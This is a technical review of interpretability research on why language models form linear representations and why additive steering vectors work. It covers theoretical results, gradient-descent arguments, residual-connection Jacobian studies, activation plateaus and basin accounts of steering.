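Jiang and colleagues model language as a list of yes-or-no concepts, such as royal and male. Each token has a value for every concept, and no two tokens have all the same values. A context determines only some of the next token's values. For example, "The ruler of a kingdom is a" determines that the next word is royal but not whether it is male, so "king" or "queen" can follow but "man" cannot. The probability of each token depends only on the values the context determines.

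The model assigns a vector f(d) to each kind of context d and a vector g(c) to each token c. The probability of c after d is

P(c | d) = exp(f(d) · g(c)) / (sum of exp(f(d) · g(c′)) over all tokens c′)

This is an ordinary output layer, where f(d) is the final normalised state and g(c) is the token's row of the unembedding matrix. The model does not represent the earlier layers, because f can assign any vector to any context.

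### Directions from equal log-odds

Suppose that "king" is three times as likely as "queen" in every context that leaves gender open. The log-odds, meaning the logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities, are then ln 3, or 1.0986. As the section on the output layer showed, they also equal the dot product of f(d) with the difference g(king) − g(queen). Call this difference (x, y), and suppose that two of the contexts have the vectors (1, 0) and (1, 1). Then

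x = 1.0986

x + y = 1.0986

so the difference must be (1.0986, 0). If "man" is also three times as likely as "woman" in both contexts, that pair satisfies the same two equations and has the same difference. The general theorem says that if a concept has the same log-odds in every context that leaves it open, and for every pair of tokens that differ only in that concept, then all these pairs have parallel differences.

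The theorem covers only directions in the span of the context vectors. If (1, 0) were the only context vector, the difference between "king" and "queen" could be (1.0986, 5) and the difference between "man" and "woman" could be (1.0986, −5), which would give a cosine of −0.91.

The condition on the log-odds is also strong, because it applies even to words that the context excludes. Jiang and colleagues argue that the condition holds if the concepts are statistically independent. But if the context (1, 1) is about a ruler, "man" and "woman" are both impossible, and the training data don't show which is more likely. The data therefore determine only the first entry of the difference for this pair, while the theorem assumes that the model also gives the impossible words a ratio of three to one.

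Concepts in real language are not independent. For example, the odds of "he" and "she" vary with the profession under discussion. For a concept that depends directly on r others, the paper proves only that the differences lie in a subspace of at most 2ʳ dimensions. This limit is eight dimensions when r is 3, but 4,096 when r is 12. LLaMA-2-7B is 4,096 dimensions wide, so at that point the result no longer restricts where the differences can lie.

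The theorem in *All or None* (Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues, 2024), mentioned earlier, has a similar limit. If two differences are parallel in one model, the theorem guarantees that they are parallel in another model with the same output distribution only within the subspace that affects the outputs. Outside that subspace, a model could distort its vectors without changing any prediction. Yet plots of real models often show parallel differences in the dominant directions. Marconato and colleagues suggest that the choice of width, the architecture or the training algorithm may rule out the distorted models.

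### The direction that gradient descent selects

Training has a different effect when the context settles a concept. In the simplified model, if the context settles gender as female, the probability of "king" must be zero. Finite vectors can't produce a probability of exactly zero, so training keeps pushing the logits of "king" and "queen" further apart.

The gradient-descent theorem isolates this pressure. It considers one context that settles a concept as true, with the vector f₁, and one that settles it as false, with the vector f₀, and keeps both vectors fixed. For each pair of tokens that differ only in this concept, training changes the difference Δ to minimise the exponential loss

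exp(−Δ · f₁) + exp(Δ · f₀)

Suppose that f₁ = (1, 2) and f₀ = (−1, 1). The loss approaches zero as Δ grows without limit along either (1, 0) or (2, 1), but gradient descent eventually turns Δ towards (1, 0), the max-margin direction, which separates the two contexts most widely. The margin of a Δ of length 1 is the smaller of Δ · f₁ and −Δ · f₀, which is 1 for (1, 0) and 0.45 for (2, 1) scaled to length 1.

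With small steps, the second entry of Δ settles near 0.23 from any starting point while the first keeps growing, so Δ turns towards (1, 0). Every pair of tokens appears in the same two contexts, so Δ turns the same way for every pair, and the cosine between the Δs of any two pairs converges to exactly 1. The proof applies a known theorem about gradient descent with exponential loss.

Reaching that limit can take a very long time, because the first entry grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. Gradient descent also never changes the part of Δ that is perpendicular to both contexts. If the vectors have a third entry that starts at 2 for one pair and −2 for another, it stays at those values. The cosine between the two differences is then 0.72 when the first entry reaches 5 and 0.92 when it reaches 10. Getting to 10 takes about 150 times as many steps as getting to 5.

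Another theorem lets the context vectors change too. When gradient descent minimises exp(−u · v), each step adds a multiple of v to u and a multiple of u to v. Starting from (1, 0) and (0, 1), one step of size 0.1 gives (1, 0.1) and (0.1, 1), which raises their cosine from 0 to 0.20. Jiang and colleagues prove that, if the vectors start perpendicular and equally long, the difference between the two contexts, f₁ − f₀, eventually points in the same direction as the token differences. An experimenter could then use one direction both to read a concept and to change it, without the causal inner product of Park and colleagues. The output probabilities alone can't determine whether the context and token differences align, because they leave the coordinates of the final state undetermined.

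### Simulations and tests on LLaMA-2

In the simulations, Jiang and colleagues generated up to twelve concepts with random dependencies, hid some of them in each example and trained a model to predict the rest. The table gives average cosines between differences for the same concept.

| Training data | Between token differences | Between context differences | Between token and context differences |
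|---|---|---|---|
| 7 concepts, all contexts and tokens | 0.995 | 0.972 | 0.981 |
| 10 concepts, at most 50 of 1,024 ways to hide concepts | 0.974 | 0.946 | 0.959 |
| 10 concepts, some tokens also missing | 0.951 | 0.777 | 0.855 |
| 12 concepts, some tokens also missing | 0.896 | 0.551 | 0.696 |

The concepts depended on one another, so equal log-odds cannot explain the high cosines in the first row. Training with Adam instead gave similar results. The context differences agree much less in the last two rows, which are closer to real language, where many combinations of concepts have no word of their own. Steering vectors are differences between contexts, so the column for context differences matters most for them.

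The predicted agreement between contexts and tokens is much weaker in LLaMA-2-7B. The researchers used pairs of sentences that differ in one or two words, such as a table that is "too wide" or "too narrow" for a doorway. The average cosine between context and token differences was 0.042 for matching pairs and 0.011 for non-matching ones. The cosine between two random vectors of this width typically has a magnitude of about 0.016. The researchers also compared the sentence pairs with the 27 concepts of Park and colleagues. The best matches, such as the wide/narrow table pair with small⇒big, reached a cosine of about 0.3. The difference between French and Spanish sentences also aligned better with token differences between languages than with unrelated concepts.

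The matching pairs score higher, as the theory predicts, and Jiang and colleagues regard this partial alignment as strong support. They attribute the low values to the complexity of language. But a cosine of 0.042 is an angle of almost 88 degrees, far from the shared direction in the theorem, and other explanations of linear features would also predict some preference for matching pairs.

### How much the simplified training problem leaves out

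The paper concludes that linear representations are not specific to an architecture. Its proofs hold without attention, MLP blocks or residual connections, but they assume that probabilities come from a softmax of dot products. When Saurez and colleagues replaced this output layer with an MLP, gradient descent did not reliably produce linearly readable states.

The gradient-descent theorem also covers only one concept and two contexts at a time, and it depends on probabilities being exactly zero. If a context makes "queen" 99 times as likely as "king", the correct log-odds are 4.6. Once the model reaches that value, training no longer pushes the difference to grow, so the argument about directions in the limit doesn't apply.

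Late in training, the result can even be the opposite of what the theorem predicts. In *Structure Before Collapse*, Zhao, Papadimitriou and Thrampoulidis (2026) trained small transformers on inputs such as "dark red, small circle", each with a single correct label such as "red circle". The labels contained no information that "red circle" and "red square" share a colour. Early in training, the final states nevertheless grouped by colour and shape. After thousands of passes through the data, this structure faded in the larger models, and states with different labels moved towards equal distances from one another. If the distances were exactly equal, the difference between the states for red and blue circles would be perpendicular to the difference between those for red and blue squares, so colour would have no common direction.

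The disagreement comes from the labels. In the model of Jiang and colleagues, some contexts leave concepts undetermined, so different tokens can follow the same context. In these experiments, every context has one label. Zhao and colleagues point out that most long contexts in real training text occur only once, which makes them similar to the contexts in these experiments. But language models usually stop training long before they fit every observed continuation perfectly, so they may never leave the early stage. On this view, linear structure comes from the path gradient descent takes during training rather than the solution it would eventually reach.

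Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026), in *How are linear representations learned?*, calculate such a route exactly for networks without nonlinear functions. They consider two concepts, such as shape and colour, and measure alignment as the cosine between the shape difference for red objects and the one for blue objects. Let ν be the strength of the part of the data in which the effect of shape depends on colour, divided by the strength of the part in which it doesn't. For a network with one hidden layer, the final alignment is

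α = (1 − √(ν_in ν_out)) / (1 + √(ν_in ν_out))

where ν_in describes the inputs and ν_out the targets. With ν_in = 0.25 and ν_out = 0.04, the final alignment is 0.82. It is 1 if either value is zero, as with targets that label shape and colour separately. In next-token prediction, ν_out may not be negligible, because each example supplies one sampled word instead of the full distribution. If the network starts with very small weights, alignment can rise almost to 1 and stay there for a long time before it falls to its final value. The amount of training and the initial weights therefore matter as well as the data.

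### From the output to the middle layers

Most steering vectors and SAEs act on middle layers, which the theorems of Jiang and colleagues do not cover. The output directions cannot simply be assumed to apply in earlier layers. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that information about the next token is present from the earliest layers, but not along the unembedding directions. We therefore need to explain why the middle layers contain a concept at all, and why they represent it as a direction when later MLP blocks could also decode other forms.

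Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, address the first part. They divide the training signal that shapes a state at one token into three components:

- Direct learning comes from the prediction of the very next token.
- Pre-caching comes from later predictions, which use the state through attention.
- Circuit sharing comes from predictions that do not use the state at all but change the weights that compute it, since a transformer applies the same weights at every position.

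In one of their tasks, the first half of each sequence is random, and the second half consists of the tokens that most often followed "A" in the first half. Recording whether the previous token was "A" while reading the first half helps a model predict the second half, but not the next random token. When the researchers blocked the gradients that train a model to compute information for later tokens, which is called pre-caching, two-layer transformers could not learn the task. In a model trained on moves in the board game Othello, linear probes could read the state of squares that did not affect the legal next moves, though less well than the state of squares that did.

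This explains why a state contains more than the next prediction requires, but not why the extra information is represented linearly. Rofin and colleagues assume linearity by defining a feature as a direction and looking for it with linear probes.

Yang and colleagues come closer to answering the second part. In deep linear networks, alignment spreads back from the targets through the layers. For example, if the inputs have an alignment of 0, the targets have an alignment of 0.9, and the network has three hidden layers, their formula gives alignments of 0.35, 0.63 and 0.80 for those layers. Trained image networks showed a similar increase with depth. These calculations assume squared error instead of the loss that language models use, and the networks have no attention.

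Yang and colleagues also suggest that nonlinear functions weaken linear structure. They prove that in very wide networks with one hidden layer, ReLU never strengthens alignment and generally weakens it. They then tested 18 pairs of languages in Gemma 4 E2B, replacing the nonlinear function in the last MLP block with the identity function. Alignment rose for all 18 pairs, and probes generalised better by about one percentage point on average. So the linear structure probably doesn't come from the MLP blocks, though here they left it largely intact.

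### Structure that is already in the text

The training data may explain much of what these accounts attribute to gradient descent. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) starts from a measure of how often two words occur near each other, compared with what their individual frequencies would predict. Simple word-embedding models learn vectors whose dot products approximate this measure.

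Suppose the value is 1 for a season with itself, 0 for neighbouring seasons and −1 for opposite ones. The dot products of the vectors (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1) equal these values, so the seasons lie on a circle. The same holds for any cycle of words if the value for each pair depends only on how far apart the two words are in the cycle. Karkada and colleagues find that this is nearly true of months. Their formulas predicted the shapes of month and year representations in word embeddings and in language models.

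The circle survived in word embeddings of moderate size even when the researchers removed every sentence that mentioned two months. Many other words also vary with the time of year, so the remaining text still contained the pattern. For concepts with separate values, such as gender, they cite an earlier result by Korchinski and others that weakly correlated concepts lead to parallel differences between word embeddings.

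On this account, a model has a straight direction for gender and a circle for months because their co-occurrence statistics differ. A theory limited to yes-or-no concepts cannot make that distinction. *I Predict Therefore I Am* (2025) extends the hidden-concept approach beyond binary concepts and uses it to interpret steering vectors, probes and SAEs together. But co-occurrence is a property of word pairs, so it can better explain how a model represents individual words than how it represents a concept such as sarcasm, which the model has to work out from a whole passage.

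### Interference between crowded features

Another argument for linear features is that they limit the effect of interference between concepts. A model stores more concepts than it has dimensions, so their directions overlap, and reading one concept picks up a little of the others. An error of 0.1 always has the same small effect if the model's response is proportional to the measured value. If the response is instead the square of that value, the same error adds 0.01 when the true value is 0 but 0.61 when it is 3. Training should therefore favor a code that responds smoothly and evenly to small errors.

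This argument is partly circular. Interference is a small error added to a reading only if the concepts already have nearly perpendicular directions, and a different kind of code would produce different errors. Also, not every nonlinear response makes errors worse. A neuron that computes ReLU(r − 0.5) outputs zero whether the reading r is 0 or 0.1, so it removes the small error.

Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, separate two claims that the argument runs together. Linear representation means that the state is a sum of one vector per feature, each multiplied by the feature's strength. Linear accessibility means that a fixed dot product recovers each strength to within a permitted error. They then ask how many dimensions a layer needs to store m features if at most k of them are active at once:

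| How later layers recover the features | Dimensions, apart from constant factors |
|---|---|
| By any method | k log(m/k) are enough |
| By fixed dot products | k² log m are enough, and at least (k² / log k) log(m/k) are necessary |

For a million features with 100 active, the first expression gives about 920. The two in the second row give about 138,000 and 20,000. Because the constant factors are missing, these numbers show how the requirements grow, not the actual widths. Doubling the number of active features roughly doubles the first requirement and quadruples the one in the second row.

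The square arises because 100 small overlaps can all shift a reading the same way. To keep their sum below the permitted error, each overlap must be 100 times smaller than that error, and the typical overlap of random directions shrinks only with the square root of the number of dimensions. In practice many overlaps would cancel, and a language model may still work despite an occasional misreading, so the difference could be smaller than these worst-case bounds imply.

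Both requirements still allow a layer to store far more features than it has dimensions, which supports the superposition hypothesis behind SAEs. But they count against the interference argument, since nonlinear decoding helps more when a layer is crowded. However, the efficient method in the first row searches for the sparsest combination of features that fits the state, which one neuron cannot do. Garg and colleagues show that adding a constant and an activation function to a dot product hardly increases the number of features it can recover. The advantage of linear accessibility may be that a single neuron in the next layer can use the feature immediately. This advantage depends on how neurons read their input rather than on interference, and an MLP block with many neurons can do more than a single neuron.

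### Recurrent networks that store tokens by size

Small recurrent networks show what gradient descent can learn when the state is small. A recurrent network reads one token at a time and updates a single state. In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024) trained GRUs, a type of recurrent network, to read up to nine random tokens and then repeat them. There were 30 possible tokens, so a separate direction for each token in each position would require 270 directions, but the smallest networks had states with only 48 or 64 entries.

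These networks used the same direction for a token in every position and recorded the position by its size. Suppose "a" is (1, 0), "b" is (0, 1), and the three positions have the sizes 1, 0.1 and 0.01. The sequence "a b a" is then

(1, 0) + (0, 0.1) + (0.01, 0) = (1.01, 0.1)

The largest part gives the first token, "a". Subtracting (1, 0) leaves (0.01, 0.1), whose largest part gives "b". Subtracting (0, 0.1) then leaves (0.01, 0), which gives the final "a". The researchers call these onion representations because the network has to remove one layer to read the next.

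To find out which code a network used, they tried three ways of changing one stored token and checked whether the network then repeated the altered sequence. The first replaced a separate linear subspace for each position, the second replaced subspaces for pairs of neighbouring tokens, and the third assumed the onion code.

| Entries in the state | One subspace per position | Subspaces for token pairs | Onion code |
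|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 0% | 1% | 87% |
| 128 | 1% | 54% | 89% |
| 256 | 18% | 97% | 91% |
| 512 | 91% | 100% | 95% |
| 1,024 | 100% | 100% | 94% |

All of these networks used gradient-based training and a linear output layer with softmax, so these conditions do not guarantee linearly decodable states. The smallest networks, where crowding is greatest, used the least linear code, which is the opposite of what the interference argument predicts.

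The onion code is still a sum, so an experimenter can replace "b" with "a" in the second position by adding 0.1 × [(1, 0) − (0, 1)]. The successful intervention did essentially this with learned vectors and sizes. Neither a linear probe on the 64-entry state nor an MLP probe that predicted all positions at once could recover the sequence. In Garg and colleagues' terms, the features are linearly represented but not linearly accessible. An additive intervention can therefore work on a state that a linear probe cannot decode, provided the experimenter knows the current token and its position.

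Csordás and colleagues did not test transformers, and they note that the code suits only tasks that recall items in a fixed order. A transformer needs it less because attention can look up earlier tokens separately. The larger networks also had enough room to store each position in its own subspace, and did so. Language models have much wider states but also far more to store, so we can't tell from the experiment whether they resemble the smaller or the larger networks.

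## The explanation from residual connections

The theorems of Jiang and colleagues hold without residual connections, but Hewitt suspects that these connections still matter. He suggests that they very likely make it easier to learn functions that use the additive flow of information, and that this is why additive interventions are "particularly (sort of) effective". He offers this as a conjecture, without a detailed mechanism or evidence.

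The conjecture is about what training finds easily, not what a transformer can compute. Suppose an early attention head should write a vector for "cold" that the output layer reads twenty layers later. In a residual network, training only has to adjust the head and the output layer, because the layers in between pass the vector on unless they learn to change it. In a plain network, all of those layers have to learn to copy it. *Training Leaves Traces* (2026), a study of how to recognise a model's origin from its weights, makes the same contrast between a plain layer, which must transmit the entire representation, and a residual layer, which learns only a correction to it.

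A steering vector resembles the output of one more sublayer, so the residual connections may carry it to later layers in the same way. But those layers learned to process vectors the model itself produces, and they may respond differently to a steering vector that is much longer or points in an unusual direction.

### Ten layers in one dimension

For small changes, we can calculate how much the residual connection helps. A layer's Jacobian is I + J, where I is the identity matrix, contributed by the residual connection, and J is the Jacobian of the vector the layer adds. A small change v therefore becomes (I + J₁)v after one layer, and after L layers it is approximately

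(I + J_L) … (I + J₂)(I + J₁) v

If the state has only one entry, each J is a single number. The table shows what happens to a change of size 1 over ten layers that all have the same J.

| J in every layer | With residual connections, (1 + J)¹⁰ | Without them, J¹⁰ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1.63 | 0.0000000000001 |
| −0.05 | 0.60 | 0.0000000000001 |
| 1 | 1,024 | 1 |
| −1 | 0 | 1 |

In the first row, the 1.63 consists of 1 from the original change, 0.5 from the ten layers' direct responses to it, and 0.13 from layers responding to one another's responses. Without the residual connections, the change almost vanishes, and so does the training signal for early layers, because it passes back through the same product.

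With J = 1, however, nearly all of the final effect comes from layers responding to one another, and with J = −1 the layers erase the change. A plain network with a derivative of 1 in every layer would preserve the change perfectly. So the residual connection helps only if training keeps J small, or at least makes the layers respond in a simple, coordinated way.

Steering also requires adding v to have a similar effect on different texts, but J varies between texts, unlike the identity. If J always lies between −0.05 and 0.05, then after ten layers the effect of adding v is between 0.60 and 1.63 times its original size, always in the intended direction. If J can be anything from −1 to 1, this factor can be anything from 0 to 1,024. The calculation also assumes that v is too small to change J, which is doubtful for many steering vectors.

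### Iterative refinement and aligned layers

The idea that residual layers make small, coordinated corrections comes from research on image networks. Papers from 2016 and 2018 described these networks as performing iterative estimation or inference, in which successive layers improve one estimate instead of each computing a new representation. *Residual Alignment* (2024), by Jianing Li and Vardan Papyan, gives a reason the layers might come to resemble one another.

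The argument uses a simplified training problem that penalises large Jacobians. Suppose two layers strengthen the same direction, one by 10% and the other by 30%. Together they multiply it by 1.1 × 1.3 = 1.43. If both strengthen it by 20%, the factor rises to 1.44, but the penalty falls because it depends on the sum of the squared strengths, which drops from 0.10 to 0.08. In the best solution, therefore, all layers act on the same direction with equal strength.

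Residual connections also make it more effective for a layer to write in the direction it reads. If a layer receives v, which has length 1, and adds 0.2v, the result has length 1.2. If it instead adds a vector of length 0.2 at right angles to v, the result has length of about 1.02. Writing in the same direction has no such advantage in a plain network, where each layer only has to write in the directions the next one reads, so the coordinates can rotate at every layer. This difference would help explain why a direction might keep its meaning across layers, as the logit lens requires.

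Aubry, Meng and colleagues (2024), in *Transformer Block Coupling and its Correlation with Generalization in LLMs*, looked for such alignment in more than 30 language models. For each layer they computed J, without the identity, and found the directions in which the layer responds most strongly. In trained models, but not in untrained ones, the directions from one layer also described the responses of other layers to a considerable extent, especially neighbouring layers. Models with stronger alignment also scored higher on benchmarks, though this correlation does not show that alignment improves a model.

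They also report that training makes the state's path through the layers straighter. To score a path, they scale each layer's step to length 1, add up the steps, and divide the number of layers by the length of the sum. A straight path scores 1. The average was 6.54 for untrained models and 4.25 for trained ones. In a model with 40 layers, steps at right angles to one another would score 6.3, and a score of 4.25 corresponds to an average cosine of about 0.03 between steps. Trained models' paths are therefore straighter than chance but far from straight. Even a straight path would not mean that the layers respond linearly to an added vector.

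In most of the trained models, the length of the state grows roughly exponentially with depth. Aubry and colleagues suggest that alignment could cause this, because multiplying the state by the same I + J in every layer would lengthen it by a constant factor. But this treats Jh as the vector that a layer adds to h. As the toy model showed for the Jacobian lens, Jh is zero for a sublayer that normalises its input, while the sublayer's output usually is not. Growth is also a poor measure of update size, because a state that becomes 5% longer may have received an update of 5% of its length in its own direction, or one of 32% at right angles to it.

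### How close trained layers are to the identity

If additive interventions work because residual connections keep layers close to the identity, trained layers should be close to it. In *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream*, Fernando and Guitchounts (2026) computed the exact Jacobians of three language models of about 4 to 8 billion parameters. In Llama 3.1 8B, the ratio of the size of J to that of the whole Jacobian, I + J, fell from 0.96 in early layers to 0.52 in late ones. If J and I are roughly perpendicular as matrices, J is about 3.6 times as large as the identity in the early layers and 0.6 times as large in the late ones, so the early layers are far from the case of J = 0.05.

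Training moved the layers away from the identity. In OLMo 3 7B, the untrained layers after the first were nearly symmetric, with eigenvalues close to 1, as expected of an identity matrix with a small addition. After training, the early and middle layers rotated changes to their input much more. *Training Leaves Traces* reports that the Jacobians of GPT-2 models were also 5 to 12 times further from preserving lengths and angles after training than at the start.

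Fernando and Guitchounts also multiplied the layers' Jacobians together to follow a change through the whole network. They measured the product's effective rank, which is high if it passes on many directions about equally and low if a few dominate. The effective rank was about 7 in Llama, out of a possible 4,096. In OLMo, training reduced it from 326 to about 42. A low effective rank does not require the other directions to disappear, so it does not establish their conclusion that only about seven survive in Llama. Amplifying five directions a hundredfold and leaving the other 4,091 unchanged would give an effective rank of about 11. Either way, what reaches the end of the network depends mostly on what the layers amplify and much less on what the residual connections carry through.

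Fernando and Guitchounts found less alignment than Aubry and colleagues did. One layer's strongest output directions matched the next layer's most sensitive input directions no better than chance. With the identity removed, the overlap between the directions that Llama's layers read and those they write stayed below 0.20, where 1 is full agreement. The two studies use different measures, so their results do not strictly contradict each other. Fernando and Guitchounts also passed each state through a layer on its own, as if the text had only one token, which leaves out attention to other tokens.

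Neighbouring layers can partly cancel each other's contributions. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng et al., 2026) measured the cosine between the vectors that successive layers add. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3, Gemma and Mistral, it was typically between −0.3 and −0.15. If the two vectors are equally long, a cosine of −0.2 means that the second layer removes a fifth of what the first added. In OLMo 7B, the pattern was absent after 5% of training, visible after 21%, and stronger later.

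Patrawala and colleagues changed the strength of one layer's output and found that the next layer adjusted its correction. The next layer removed the whole change in some directions (J = −1 in the table) and reinforced it in a smaller set of directions. They suggest that this is one reason why steering often needs very strong vectors. Steering can still be predictable if the next layer always removes the same fraction of a vector, because an experimenter can then compensate with a larger coefficient. The correction did grow roughly in proportion to the previous layer's output, so this part of the network may be more linear than the word "correction" suggests.

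### A 32-dimensional model of steering

Layers that are far from the identity can still have predictable effects. Nettasinghe and Joseph (2026), in *As Language Models Scale, Low-order Linear Depth Dynamics Emerge*, tried to predict at which layer of a GPT-2 model a steering vector would have the largest effect. They used ten tasks with two possible labels, such as positive and negative reviews, and proceeded in four steps:

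1. At each layer, they made a difference-of-means vector for the two labels and scaled it to length 1.
2. They chose 32 directions per layer, namely this concept direction and 31 others that changes along it tend to reach in later layers.
3. They computed how each layer transforms small changes within these 32 directions, and multiplied the results to predict the effect on the final state's position along the concept direction.
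4. They added and subtracted a small multiple of the concept direction in the real model, using new prompts, and compared the measured effects with the predictions.

The mean rank correlation between predicted and measured effects across layers was about 0.77 in GPT-2, 0.81 in GPT-2-medium and 0.995 in GPT-2-large.

Some of this agreement would occur in any smooth network, because the product of the full Jacobians correctly predicts the effect of a sufficiently small change even if the weights are random. But here 32 directions were enough in a model with 1,280 dimensions, and the agreement held over a wide range of step sizes, from 0.01 to 0.5. The predictions also carried over to new prompts, at least on average, which would not happen if every text used different directions.

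Nettasinghe and Joseph then used the linear model to spread a steering vector over several layers. Suppose a vector has an effect of 3 per unit at one layer and 1 per unit at another, and the target is a total shift of 1. Coefficients of 0.3 and 0.1 reach the target with a sum of squares, or "energy", of 0.10, while equal coefficients of 0.25 need 0.125. In GPT-2-large, equal coefficients generally needed about two to five times as much energy as the coefficients the linear model recommended.

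These tests do not cover ordinary steering. The target shifts were at most 0.2 along one direction of the final state, and the study did not test whether the model wrote different text. It changed only the last token's state and kept the rest of the context fixed. Keeping the context fixed makes no difference to a single prediction, because earlier tokens cannot attend to later ones, but many steering methods add a vector at every token and let the model continue writing.

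The trend with size rests on three models from one old family, and they also differ in depth. GPT-2 has 12 layers and GPT-2-large has 36, so the correlations compare profiles with different numbers of points. In some tasks the effect rose towards the last layers, and a rule that predicted larger effects in later layers would have scored well there. GPT-2 was one of the two families in which Patrawala and colleagues found no systematic correction between neighbouring layers, so newer models may be harder to predict.

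### An exact linear map for one input

*Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models* (Golden, 2025) seems to make a much stronger claim. For a given text, a set of matrices, one for each input token, reproduces the model's final state with a relative error below 10⁻¹³. The method works for current models such as Llama 3, Gemma 3 and Qwen 3, including their MLP blocks and normalisation.

It writes each operation as A(x)x, where the matrix A(x) depends on the input x, and then freezes A(x) at its value for one text. RMSNorm, for example, becomes division by a fixed number, and attention becomes a sum with fixed weights. Similarly, f(x) = x² can be written as x times x, and freezing the first factor at x = 3 gives the linear function 3x. This function correctly returns 9 at x = 3, but at x = 4 it returns 12 instead of 16. It is also wrong for small changes from 3, because it rises by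 3 per unit while x² rises by 6 per unit at that point. The frozen map is therefore not even a local approximation, and it cannot be used to predict the effect of adding a vector.

Golden says that the matrices hold for one input only and would be very different for a nearby input. An earlier version of the paper was titled *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings*, which could give the opposite impression. Exact agreement at one input is also easy to achieve in principle, since for any nonzero vector x and any output y, some matrix maps x to y.

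For "The bridge out of Marin is the", a few directions accounted for most of each matrix, and many of those directions decoded to words such as "bridge" and "highway". A matrix computed from "The Golden Gate" also made three models mention the Golden Gate Bridge in unrelated sentences. These pilot examples suggest that some structure carries over between texts, which the exact reconstruction could not show.

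### Activation plateaus

Evidence from larger changes supports a linear account less strongly. When Janiak and colleagues moved one state towards another in small steps, they found flat stretches between jumps, which are known as activation plateaus. In *Activation plateaus* (2025), Matthew Shinkle and Stefan Heimersheim studied where these plateaus come from in GPT-2-large, the model for which the 32-dimensional predictions worked best.

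The plateaus formed gradually, and the boundary between them became sharper with every layer. They remained when Shinkle and Heimersheim fixed the outputs of the attention blocks at their averages over all steps, but disappeared when they did the same with the MLP blocks. Plateaus also occurred in a version of the model without LayerNorm. So the MLP blocks cause the plateaus, while the residual connections alone would carry each step forward evenly.

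A plateau can appear even if the layers don't remove the added vector. These studies measure the change relative to the distance between the two original outputs. If that distance is 500 by the end, a vector of length 2 that is still unchanged accounts for only 0.4% of it. The residual connection may preserve the vector, but the vector has little effect until it is large enough for the MLP blocks to amplify.

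Plateaus are compatible with the accurate linear predictions in GPT-2-large, because a small step within a plateau can have an effect that is weak but still proportional to the step. Janiak and colleagues found that the jumps became sharper in larger models, whereas Nettasinghe and Joseph found that the effects of small steps became easier to predict. Both can be true, because a prediction that holds within one plateau may fail beyond its edge.

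Concept directions seem to have a special role at these edges. In *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) rotated early states in six models towards different directions and recorded the angle at which the later state changed substantially. They compared single concepts, such as gender or wealth, with mixtures of two. If only the size of a change mattered, equally sensitive directions and their mixtures would reach the edge at the same distance. For concept directions made from contrasting prompts, the mixtures had to go further. The measured exponent was about 2.3, where 2 would mean no preference, so an equal mixture had to go only about 5% further. Random directions showed no preference.

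Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim interpret this as error correction. A model that stores many overlapping features has to suppress small accidental readings while preserving real features. If they are right, steering along a concept direction works partly because nonlinear layers have learned to respond to that direction, not because they are close to linear.

### Steering as a switch

*Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins* (Finlayson, Pernice et al., 2026) proposes that steering moves a state from one region, or "basin", to another, and that later layers then pull it towards the states that normally occur there.

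A one-dimensional network shows how this could work. Suppose −1 stands for English and 1 for Chinese, and each layer moves the state halfway towards whichever of the two values has the same sign. The update is still additive, since each layer adds half the remaining distance. The table shows the effect of adding a number to the state −1.

| Number added | State after the addition | After three layers | After ten layers |
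|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | −0.4 | −0.925 | −1.00 |
| 1.4 | 0.4 | 0.925 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 2 | 1.125 | 1.00 |

Small additions have almost no lasting effect, while additions of 1.4 and 3 lead to the same result. An experimenter who tried only large additions would conclude that the vector works reliably, but one who measured only the Jacobian at −1 would predict that steering fails, because ten layers shrink a small change to about a thousandth of its size.

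Finlayson and colleagues found signs of such regions in real models. In Llama 3 8B Instruct, states from refusals and from compliant answers lay in different basins. When they moved only the state of the first answer token into the refusal basin, the model refused a harmless question. They also created artificial states with the same average and covariance as real ones. Unlike real states, these often became shorter in the next layer, which requires the layer to add a vector pointing partly in the opposite direction to the state. The artificial states then gradually came to behave like real ones.

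They tested the idea further by steering Llama 3.1 from English to Chinese. For each token, their adaptive method set the steering strength to place the state at the bottom of the next basin. They compared this method with tuned and untuned fixed strengths, and with the best possible strength for each token, chosen after seeing the results. The table gives the shares of tokens on general web text for which the steered model's top choice was Chinese and for which it was clearly not Chinese.

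| Strength | Chinese | Not Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed, untuned | 58.6% | 18.7% |
| Fixed, tuned | 74.8% | 8.2% |
| Adaptive | 77.9% | 6.6% |
| Best possible for each token | 82.4% | 3.9% |

The adaptive method did better than a tuned fixed strength, as the basin account predicts, but only by a few percentage points. One fixed vector at one fixed strength produced most of the effect. The study is exploratory, and this test covers only one pair of languages, which have different scripts.

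The basin account nevertheless explains several earlier results better than small, near-linear updates do. It allows vectors to work at 26 or 77 times the length of the natural difference, as Shih and colleagues found, and it allows quite different vectors to have the same effect, because many routes can lead into one basin. It does not require residual connections, since a plain network could also pull its states towards a few typical values.

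### Networks without residual connections

Residual connections are not necessary for linear features, at least for those that follow directly from word statistics. The simplest counterexample is word embeddings, which have no layers for a residual connection to bypass but still contain the circles for months and parallel differences for gender described in the previous section.

Some image networks show that local linearity does not depend on residual connections either. Golden's method extends earlier work on image-denoising networks with ReLU and no added constants. In such a network, the ordinary Jacobian times the input gives the output exactly, and the same Jacobian can also work for similar inputs. This follows from ReLU, so it holds with or without residual connections.

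Recurrent networks are a less clear test. The GRUs that Csordás and colleagues studied carry over part of the old state at each step, which is similar to a residual connection with adjustable weights. The wide networks learned separate linear subspaces and the narrow ones learned the onion code, although both carry information forward in the same way.

Residual connections are also not sufficient for these methods to work. An untrained transformer has them, stays close to the identity and responds almost linearly to changes, but it has learned no concepts that a steering vector could change. Even among trained transformers with residual connections, the logit lens works much better on GPT-2 than on GPT-Neo. In the looped model Ouro, it works better at the end of a pass than in the middle.

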